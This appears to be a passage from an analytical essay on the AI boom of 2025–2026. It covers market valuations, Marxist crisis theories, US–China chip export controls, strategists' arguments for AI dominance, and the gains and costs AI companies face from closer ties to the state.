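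All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. The two companies count revenue differently. When a cloud provider sells Claude to a customer, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, but OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut on some comparable deals. Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited. In October, OpenAI gave an annualised figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier, so Timcke's complaint about the quality of the data still holds.

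### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). An index of chip-makers fell by as much as 11.2 per cent that day. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than 4 per cent on 25 November, and The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) described the loss as part of a slide lasting weeks. Shares fell again on 4 December, and Oracle's reached their lowest price in more than three years.

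Timcke would expect part of this. Investors worried about how companies would finance data centres and whether the spending would pay off. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose to a record. But investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction, and political resistance to new data centres is a different problem from a shortage of profit. Analysts at the bank UBS thought that pauses in building could put about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. A scandal at Nvidia and its late quarterly accounts also pushed prices down.

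Anthropic's shares rose while most others fell. The company went public on 19 November, raised a record $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, although the wider market fell by more than 2 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). On 4 December chip shares lost 6.4 per cent while Anthropic rose for a seventh day to a new high, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. Investors seem to have been choosing between AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they bought AI mainly because they had nowhere else to invest. A Marxist could answer that booms often end with investors crowding into a few favoured companies.

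### Objections and replies

Most economists reject the labour theory of value. They think machines and ideas can add value too, and that prices also depend on scarcity and demand. If they are right, a company can replace most of its workers without undermining its profits. The rate of profit need not fall even on Marx's own terms. In the example above, machinery more than doubled and the surplus stayed at 20, but firms buy machinery to get more out of each worker. If the surplus had risen to 40, the rate of profit would have stayed at 20 per cent (40 / 200). The economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices, the average rate of profit cannot fall.

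Andrew Kliman, whose work Timcke cites, replies that Okishio valued machinery at its new, lower price, whereas firms must earn a return on what they paid. This matters for AI companies, whose chips lose value quickly. Timcke also cites Esteban Maito's estimate that profit rates across 14 countries have tended to fall since the nineteenth century, with partial recoveries. Such a trend would also fit the mainstream economic idea that each extra machine adds less than the one before. Defenders of the crisis account could therefore drop the labour theory of value and keep the rest, provided that returns outside AI were poor before the boom.

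For the United States that is doubtful. In the early 2020s, after-tax corporate profits were a larger share of national income than in almost any period since the Second World War. However, a few technology companies earned much of that profit, and a large share of income does not guarantee a high return on capital. Interest rates are also evidence against a glut of capital. In December 2026 the American government was paying about 5 per cent on ten-year bonds, and investors expected the central bank to raise its rate. Anyone with nothing better to invest in could have bought those bonds. Part of the 5 per cent only makes up for inflation, though, and borrowing to build data centres may itself have pushed rates up.

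Another objection is that investors in data centres are buying physical assets, not engaging in financial speculation. New Left Review answers that these assets don't last. Almost three-quarters of the cost of data-centre capacity goes on computing equipment, mostly chips that companies must replace often, whereas railways and fibre-optic cables stayed useful long after the booms in which they were built. Borrowers usually pay only the interest on data-centre loans and expect to refinance the whole debt after five to seven years, when the chips may be almost worthless. This is a good reason to worry about lenders. But because the chips must earn back their cost within a few years, investors will find out fairly soon whether the profits are real.

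Arrighi's cycles are weaker evidence than Marx's formula, because there are only three or four of them and the AI boom differs from the earlier periods of decline. Dutch capital helped to finance Britain's rise and British capital helped to finance that of the United States, whereas private investors have put far more money into American AI than into Chinese AI. Arrighi knew that the United States was already unusual, since it borrowed from abroad while earlier leaders had lent. Speculative booms also happen in powers that are nowhere near decline. Britain had a railway mania in the 1840s, and an American railway boom ended in the panic of 1873, when the country was still rising. Timcke can answer that he relies on a fifty-year shift towards finance, not on one boom, but his figure for finance's share of profits stops at its peak in 2006, and the share has since fallen well below it.

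The crisis account is also hard to refute. Its supporters can treat high share prices as speculation and falling prices as the correction, and Marxists can explain weak investment outside AI either by too little profit, as Timcke does, or by too much, as Baran and Sweezy did. Timcke leaves open whether AI will lead to American renewal, Chinese succession, a divided world or a general crisis, but every outcome he foresees for the industry involves a substantial destruction of capital. He will have been wrong about that if AI companies pay for a full generation of chips from customer revenue, without large write-offs or new rescues by investors.

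An AI crash would show that investors had paid too much, not that the United States was losing its dominant position. The dot-com crash of 2000 wiped out many internet companies, but American firms dominated the internet for the next two decades. New Left Review raises the possibility that an upheaval in the AI industry would benefit the largest technology companies, though it also describes growing obstacles for them.

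## What drives governments and companies to build advanced AI?

Timcke's theory of the AI boom does not depend on anyone intending the boom, but the claim that a weakening power turns to AI to keep its place is about intentions. That claim therefore has to fit both what officials and executives say they want and what they do when their aims conflict.

### What American officials say

The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* with a quotation from Trump, who called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" because competitors were racing to exploit the same technology. In the White House (2025) press release, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said America must "continue to be the dominant force" in AI. Both men spoke of a lead over rivals, and neither said the country was losing it.

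The administration also expected AI to speed up science, revive manufacturing and create work for electricians and technicians. Under its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), American companies should export chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance, so that allies would not come to depend on a rival. The government should also keep advanced compute away from adversaries. The plan does not explain what to do when a company wants to sell chips to an adversary, and that question soon divided the administration.

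### The strategists' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for winning the AI race in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, working day and night. He argues that if some of them designed weapons, a century of military progress could take less than a decade.

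Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons, a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects it to prevail even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles.

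He does not assume that the United States will win. He thinks China can make good enough chips, notes that in a decade it added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has, and expects it to steal American algorithms unless the laboratories improve their security. He also argues that a lead makes AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He dismisses a treaty as unstable, since whichever side broke it first might win everything. He wants the United States to get ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as it used its nuclear lead to help create the non-proliferation regime.

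Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. It was managing more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He therefore gains if governments follow his advice, though he may also have invested because he believes his forecasts. The blogger Dubach checked those forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

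Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers an alliance to American dominance. In October 2024 he proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. *The Hopium Wars*, a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the passage. The alliance would use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. Amodei hoped that the result might be an "eternal 1991", a phrase also quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving the United States without an equal. Of these strategists, Amodei therefore expresses most plainly a wish to keep a position that is being lost, though he wants to keep it for democracies in general.

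In January 2025, Amodei and the former security official Matt Pottinger wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that Trump could establish a "historic advantage" for the free world, and called for strong export controls (Amodei, 2025). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre with 100 million virtual geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on drones. A country three years behind, he writes, could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes an alliance of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, defend each other, and coordinate drug approvals so that new medicines spread faster. Other countries could join later if they met the alliance's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. According to The Decoder, he also argued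 in January 2026 that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic rivals.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, calls for American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. The paper rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over the ability of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability. The policy would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

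The consulting firm American Global Strategies also wants the United States to win the AI race, but by selling more AI. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint" and predicts that the winner will be the country that gets the rest of the world to adopt its AI. The paper credits China with low production costs, free models and half of the world's AI engineers, and says that regulation, slow permits and government debt are holding the United States back. It expects success at home to raise productivity, bring back factories and strengthen the dollar. The firm thinks that export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful, because China is developing its own substitutes and American companies are losing sales. It also predicts that whichever country ends up with the largest AI industry will have a significant presence in the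 Chinese market.

These writers share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect power to come from having the most capable systems, so they want to keep chips from China. American Global Strategies expects it to come from having the most customers, so it is wary of any rule that would drive customers away.

### A lasting decisive advantage

The case for denying chips draws on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, says a superintelligence might provide one by disabling an enemy's military communications or by improving itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

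The advantage would last only if the leader used it before rivals caught up, rivals could not copy or steal the system, and the leader could control what it had built. Tegmark thinks the leader could not control it, and that machines would be the only winners of a race between the United States and China.

Wang doubts the other conditions. He argues that Chinese laboratories are not years behind, so they would probably build a superintelligence soon after the Americans did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind also said China was only months behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Drexel adds that many people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting American advantage, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb after four years.

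Nuclear weapons may be a poor comparison, though, because they don't help their owners design better ones, as Anthropic argues AI does. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models increasingly help to build their successors, so a small lead could grow. That depends on whether AI speeds up the leader's research faster than the leader's methods leak to others.

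Who believes this theory matters more for the question of motive than whether it is true. A government that believed it would treat every advanced chip sold to China as a danger and give up a great deal to prevent the sale.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Biden administration's Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the best AI chips, or the machines needed to make them, without a licence. Its rules defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those connections and sold the modified chips to China legally. A year later the department closed that gap, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

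Several of the officials responsible had worried about AI for years. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who came from a research centre in Washington. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Biden's advisers took up the idea that AI matching human abilities was near and that the first country to build it would stay ahead. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the institutes that shaped this policy. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, which capped chip sales to most of the world. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, reports that the framework provoked a backlash from allies.

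Trump kept the goal of winning but changed the method. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In May it rescinded Biden's framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states, and in the summer it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Less than five months earlier, his Action Plan had called denying compute to adversaries a matter of national security and had recommended new ways to track chips that ended up in the wrong country.

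The Commerce Department issued the detailed rule in January 2026. Nvidia had to certify that the exports would not leave American customers short, and China could receive at most half as much H200 computing power as American customers had bought. Then Chinese officials held up the sales. Customs officers reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and companies were told to buy them only when necessary. In late February Nvidia reported that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. By June, Amodei was backing two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would tighten controls on chip-making machines and give lawmakers more say over chip sales.

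### Would a government bent on primacy sell the chips?

If the US government expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power, as Aschenbrenner does, it would not have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, its main rival, in exchange for a share of the revenue. At Davos, six weeks after Trump announced the decision, Amodei compared AI chips with nuclear weapons.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had a different idea of primacy. He said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If Chinese companies built their AI on Nvidia chips, they would depend on American technology, and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, would lose the customers it needed to improve. Some in the White House also rejected the belief behind the controls. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The Chinese reaction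 partly supports Sacks, because officials in Beijing would have had little reason to discourage companies from buying better chips unless they too saw dependence on Nvidia as a weakness. But it also shows the limits of his plan, since a government can refuse to become dependent.

By then the controls had a mixed record, which gave Sacks another argument. An article in Lawfare argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed despite three years of restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese models that anyone can download rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity, which depends heavily on price. Anthropic replies that the controls have limited China's computing power, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing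 power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It blames the small gap in ability on smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It also warns that if China had plenty of American chips, it could sell its own older chips to poorer countries, which would undermine the market share that Sacks wanted to protect.

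Neither theory of primacy explains the 25 per cent payment. If a sale threatens national security, a payment does not make it safe, and if the aim is to make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, a charge works against it. The payment looks more like the result of bargaining with a company that wanted the sales. The decision also came a few weeks after the United States and China agreed a trade truce, under which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

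Biden's conduct fits fairly well with that of a leading power defending its lead, since his officials gave up sales and annoyed allies to protect it. Trump's officials call for dominance just as loudly, but they disagree about what it consists of and have traded some of it for money and diplomatic peace. This is weak support for the idea that fear of decline drives American policy, though fear could still be one motive among several.

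### What Chinese plans emphasise

China set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its more recent plans focus on using the technology. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and consumer goods, with a target of 70 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The document does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its most urgent priorities are economic growth and the ageing population. On AGI, the 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

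Official documents may leave out a government's real priorities, so spending and organisation are better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted move to bring China's compute under central control, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's emphasis on adopting AI may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that this approach suits a country with fewer advanced chips but a lot of industry and data.

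American strategists interpret China's aims differently. American Global Strategies believes that the Communist Party ties victory in AI to national rejuvenation and to replacing the United States as the leading power. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, and to the military's use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government can want AI for factories and hospitals and also give it to its army, so both interpretations can be true.

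Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI laboratories, reports that concern about the dangers of frontier AI is growing among those laboratories' researchers and in Chinese policy circles, but that the laboratories are still less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. Laboratories might neglect such tests because they are racing to beat the Americans or because they are in a hurry to sell their products.

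Ageing is a domestic problem that would push China towards automation even if the United States did not exist. This weakens one possible defence of the decline account, that China fears decline too because its workforce is shrinking.

### States with no supremacy to defend

The United Arab Emirates is a useful test of whether states build AI to hold on to their position, because it has never set the rules of the world economy. It appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, about three months after China published its AI development plan. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released its own language model, Falcon, in 2023. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and US governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined the first stage.

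Emirati leaders want income that will outlast oil, and selling computing power suits a country with cheap energy and a lot of money. As in the decline account, they fear losing a position, but the position at risk is their prosperity. Their plan also depends on the leading power, because the chips are American and the US government decides whether they can be exported to the Emirates.

Other governments have other reasons. South Koreans began to push for their own models after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also describes a model that Singapore's government developed to handle languages such as Indonesian better than the leading companies' models do. India, a rising power, approved a national AI programme worth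 about $1.25 billion in March 2024 and is building language models. France wants a "third pole" to balance the United States and China, and has worked with the Emirates and India towards it. Canada funds domestic compute with the stated aim of staying competitive.

These states want AI for reasons unrelated to defending first place. But none of them is spending enough to match OpenAI, so they are not evidence that everyone pursues frontier AI as hard as the United States does. Companies that sell AI hardware encourage governments to want it. Yew and colleagues compare an Nvidia map of "sovereign AI" customers, from a 2024 investor presentation, with a 1942 map on which the oil company Esso called oil the key to victory. They argue that both companies were selling their product as a source of national power. A government that buys an "AI factory" full of Nvidia chips may depend less on foreign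 models, but it then depends on a foreign chip supplier.

### Why people founded the laboratories

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, but two of the leading laboratories are older than that. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014. Scientific ambition strongly motivated many researchers in those years. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that he feared how governments would use the technology but found the prospect of discovery "too sweet" to give up.

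Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in December 2015, were worried that Google would develop advanced AI first. Altman had written to Musk that spring that humanity probably couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, in an email made public years later in a lawsuit between the two men. They set OpenAI up as a non-profit so that investors' demands would not shape its research. But OpenAI needed more money for compute, so in 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took investment from Microsoft.

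Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Michael Froman, interviewing Amodei for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, raised the cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of mission was "all marketing". One way to judge is to look for decisions that cost the company money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. It was the only frontier company to do so, according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025), who had helped design Biden's chip controls and was by then working for Anthropic. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The decision is easier to explain if Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about China, though a company interested only in profit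 might also have made it, to stop Chinese rivals from copying its models.

Anthropic, however, was not founded mainly on that belief. Its founders were reacting to OpenAI, and OpenAI's founders to Google, both American companies. Each new laboratory that promised to build AI more safely also gave the existing ones another competitor.

The laboratories kept working on AGI before there was much money in it because they believed it was close. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects public statements by company leaders, including Amodei's prediction that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Both he and Altman say that democracies must build such AI before authoritarian states do. Altman was already using the Chinese threat to ask for government money in 2017, so such statements also have a commercial use.

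Once there was a large market, competition between companies became the most visible motive. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release because they feared for their search business. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He feared that Meta would be left out of the most important new technology. A Chinese victory would hurt the United States, but Meta could also lose to another American company, such as Google.

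### Private and public money

The American government has paid for very little of the work on advanced AI, whereas it paid for much of the work on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. This suggests that it is not the main force behind advanced AI. The private figures below are investments in AI companies, taken from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. The federal figures are budgets for civilian AI research and the Pentagon's funding requests for AI.

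| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment in the United States | $52.9 billion | $109.1 billion |
| Federal civilian AI research | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion (requested) |
| Pentagon request for AI | about $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Private dollars per federal dollar | about 23 | about 29 |

Timcke put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, more than five times the 2021 figure. These figures understate the gap because they leave out what large companies spend from their own income. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres.

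The comparison has weaknesses. It leaves out secret budgets and the AI that the Pentagon buys within other programmes. The Pentagon's plans have also grown, and for 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, mostly for drones and other unmanned vehicles. A government can also help at little cost to the treasury, for example by speeding up permits for data centres or pressing other countries to buy American chips. And it may not need to spend much on something that investors are already paying for.

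Still, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI in 2024, Congress did not create one. The $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024 was about a fifth of one per cent of American military spending, which seems too little if officials were staking the country's position on AI.

### What each explanation predicts

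The explanations can overlap, and people in the same company or government may have different reasons. Fear of losing ground to China helps explain why officials treat AI as a security matter and restricted chip sales. It is a much weaker explanation for why the laboratories exist or why investors fund them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a declining power in its place | The government pays for AI as its lead shrinks and withholds key technology from its rival. States with no lead to defend show less interest. | Biden's officials restricted chips at a cost, but Trump allowed H200 sales. Federal money was a small fraction of private money. China, India and the Emirates also made AI a national priority. |
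| Profit and competition between firms | Spending follows expected revenue and rivals' products. Companies resist rules that cost them sales. | Private investment rose more than fivefold in four years. Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks, and Nvidia opposed the chip controls. Anthropic gave up some customers, which fits less well. |
| Belief that AGI will be decisive | Believers guard chips and secrets, and want a state project. | Biden's advisers, Aschenbrenner and Amodei favoured denying chips to China. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and Congress did not create a state project. |
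| Scientific ambition | Researchers start before there is much money or official interest. | DeepMind began in 2010. Scientific ambition alone cannot explain hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. |
| Building AI more safely than others would | Founders leave or avoid a company they distrust and accept some losses. | OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's left OpenAI. Both companies later took large sums from investors and joined the commercial race. |
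| Growth, ageing and independence from foreign suppliers | Governments favour adoption and local models, whatever their rank. | The AI+ Initiative concentrates on adoption. South Korea and Singapore wanted models that suit their own politics and languages. |

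## What do AI companies gain and lose from closer ties to the state?

Private investors put far more money into American AI than the government does, so the leading laboratories can do without state funding. But they need the state for things that investors cannot supply, such as building permits, protection from rivals and favourable rules. In return, the state may want a say over what they build and who can buy it. AI companies benefit from state control only if what they gain is worth more to them than the freedom they give up.

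### What a government can offer

Contracts are the most visible gain, but a small one for the leading laboratories. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about 0.3 per cent of the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was taking in by late 2026. Companies that specialise in defence gain much more. According to Transformer, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, won a $249 million deal in 2022.

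A loan guarantee is a government's promise to repay the lender if the borrower cannot, which makes borrowing cheaper. On $100 billion of debt, an interest rate two percentage points lower would save a company $2 billion a year. OpenAI has discussed federal guarantees for chip plants but not for data centres, according to The Financial Express. In November 2025 its finance chief suggested the government might "backstop" the financing of its chips. She withdrew the remark after a hostile reaction, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

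Data centres also need land, grid connections and permits, and local opponents can delay any of these. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available. Such help costs the treasury little, but it can be worth more than a government contract to a company short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies also want relief from state laws, because US states have written many of the country's AI rules. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for relief from state rules. This is the clearest example of a company offering the government access to its models in exchange for something it wanted, although OpenAI could have withdrawn that access later. Congress did not provide the relief. In July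 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead.

The government can also protect companies from foreign rivals. Besides restricting chip sales to China, the White House announced in April 2026 that it would act against the unauthorised distillation of American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had accused Chinese companies of the practice. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a CNAS paper by Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), explains that a company has less reason to pay for its next model if a competitor can cheaply copy its current, expensive one within months.

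Finally, a company that officials regard as a partner may expect gentler treatment if voters turn against AI. That expectation is the most plausible explanation for OpenAI's offer of shares to the government in 2026.

### What closer ties can cost

The most immediate loss for AI companies is foreign customers. Many governments want AI that Washington cannot switch off. In June 2026 they saw that it could, when Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) recounts. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. American companies face this problem even if they keep their distance from officials, because American law still applies to them. But a company that advertises its closeness to Washington gives foreign buyers another reason to look elsewhere.

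Companies also lose some freedom to decide how customers use their products. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is an example. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that governments are cautious customers because a mistake by a military system can kill people, but that governments may also press companies to remove safeguards.

Employees may object too. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Few engineers can build frontier models, and companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, so losing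 even a handful can be expensive. But Google's reversal suggests that staff can delay military work more easily than prevent it.

The worst outcome for owners is that the state takes their company. In June 2026 Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He partly blamed companies that boast about replacing workers with AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

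### A worked example

An invented company can show how these gains and costs combine. Let G be what it gains each year from closer ties, L the foreign sales it loses, T what it would lose in a takeover, and p the chance of one. Then

net gain = G − L − p × T.

Suppose G is $10 billion, L is $5 billion and T is $40 billion. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, the expected loss from it is $4 billion and the company comes out $1 billion ahead. At 15 per cent, the expected loss is $6 billion and the company is $1 billion worse off. It breaks even at 12.5 per cent, which is 5 divided by 40. A small change in the estimated chance of a takeover can therefore reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely.

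The formula assumes that a company without ties would face no risk of takeover. If the chance were 10 per cent with or without ties, the risk would not affect the choice, and closer ties would be worth $5 billion a year. If ties reduced the chance from 15 to 10 per cent, they would be worth $7 billion. Two executives with the same sales figures could therefore make opposite choices if one thinks working with the government makes a takeover more likely and the other thinks it makes one less likely.

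Gains and losses also vary between companies. Palantir has few sales in China to lose, while Nvidia has many. When the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. A founder who cares about running the company may also refuse a bargain with the state that an ordinary shareholder would accept.

### Using the race with China to win policy

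Transformer's history of the race narrative draws on a study, unpublished at the time, by its writer with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, and two others. The history traces companies' use of the argument to 2018, when the US Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. A photographer captured his notes for the hearings, which said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because he did not mean to publish the notes, they are better evidence than a speech that the argument was planned, though he may also have believed it.

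*Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023), a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, shows how the same argument went from an occasional talking point to a regular part of debates about competition law, privacy and military spending. Defence companies used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War".

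OpenAI had used the argument earlier. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and refers to it in every proposal. Its requests included faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

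The White House adopted much of this, but its officials already favoured light regulation, so the submission may have changed little. Many people in the administration also came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a manager at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The Action Plan did not address copyright, where the company's request was more contentious, but Trump supported the companies' position in a speech on the day the plan was released.

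Opponents of regulation also used the argument in California. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. The US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws even though the ban's supporters had also warned about China. Companies clearly use the idea of a race with China to ask for favourable policy, but the evidence that this is why they get it is weaker.

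By 2025 the industry was also spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a fund that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with the candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that would help China overtake the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about that much every hour and a half in 2026. Meta started two more super PACs. Anthropic supported the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours safety rules and export controls.

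### The offer of shares in OpenAI

In early 2025 Altman first suggested that the government take a stake in OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. That August the Trump administration converted subsidies for the chip-maker Intel into 9.9 per cent of its shares. By June 2026 the administration held stakes in about 20 companies, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to American households.

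On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would require the largest AI companies to hand over half their shares in a one-time tax. A public fund would hold the shares, vote with them and pay a yearly dividend to Americans. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), companies would also have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the definition of an AI company was broad enough to include data centres and robotics.

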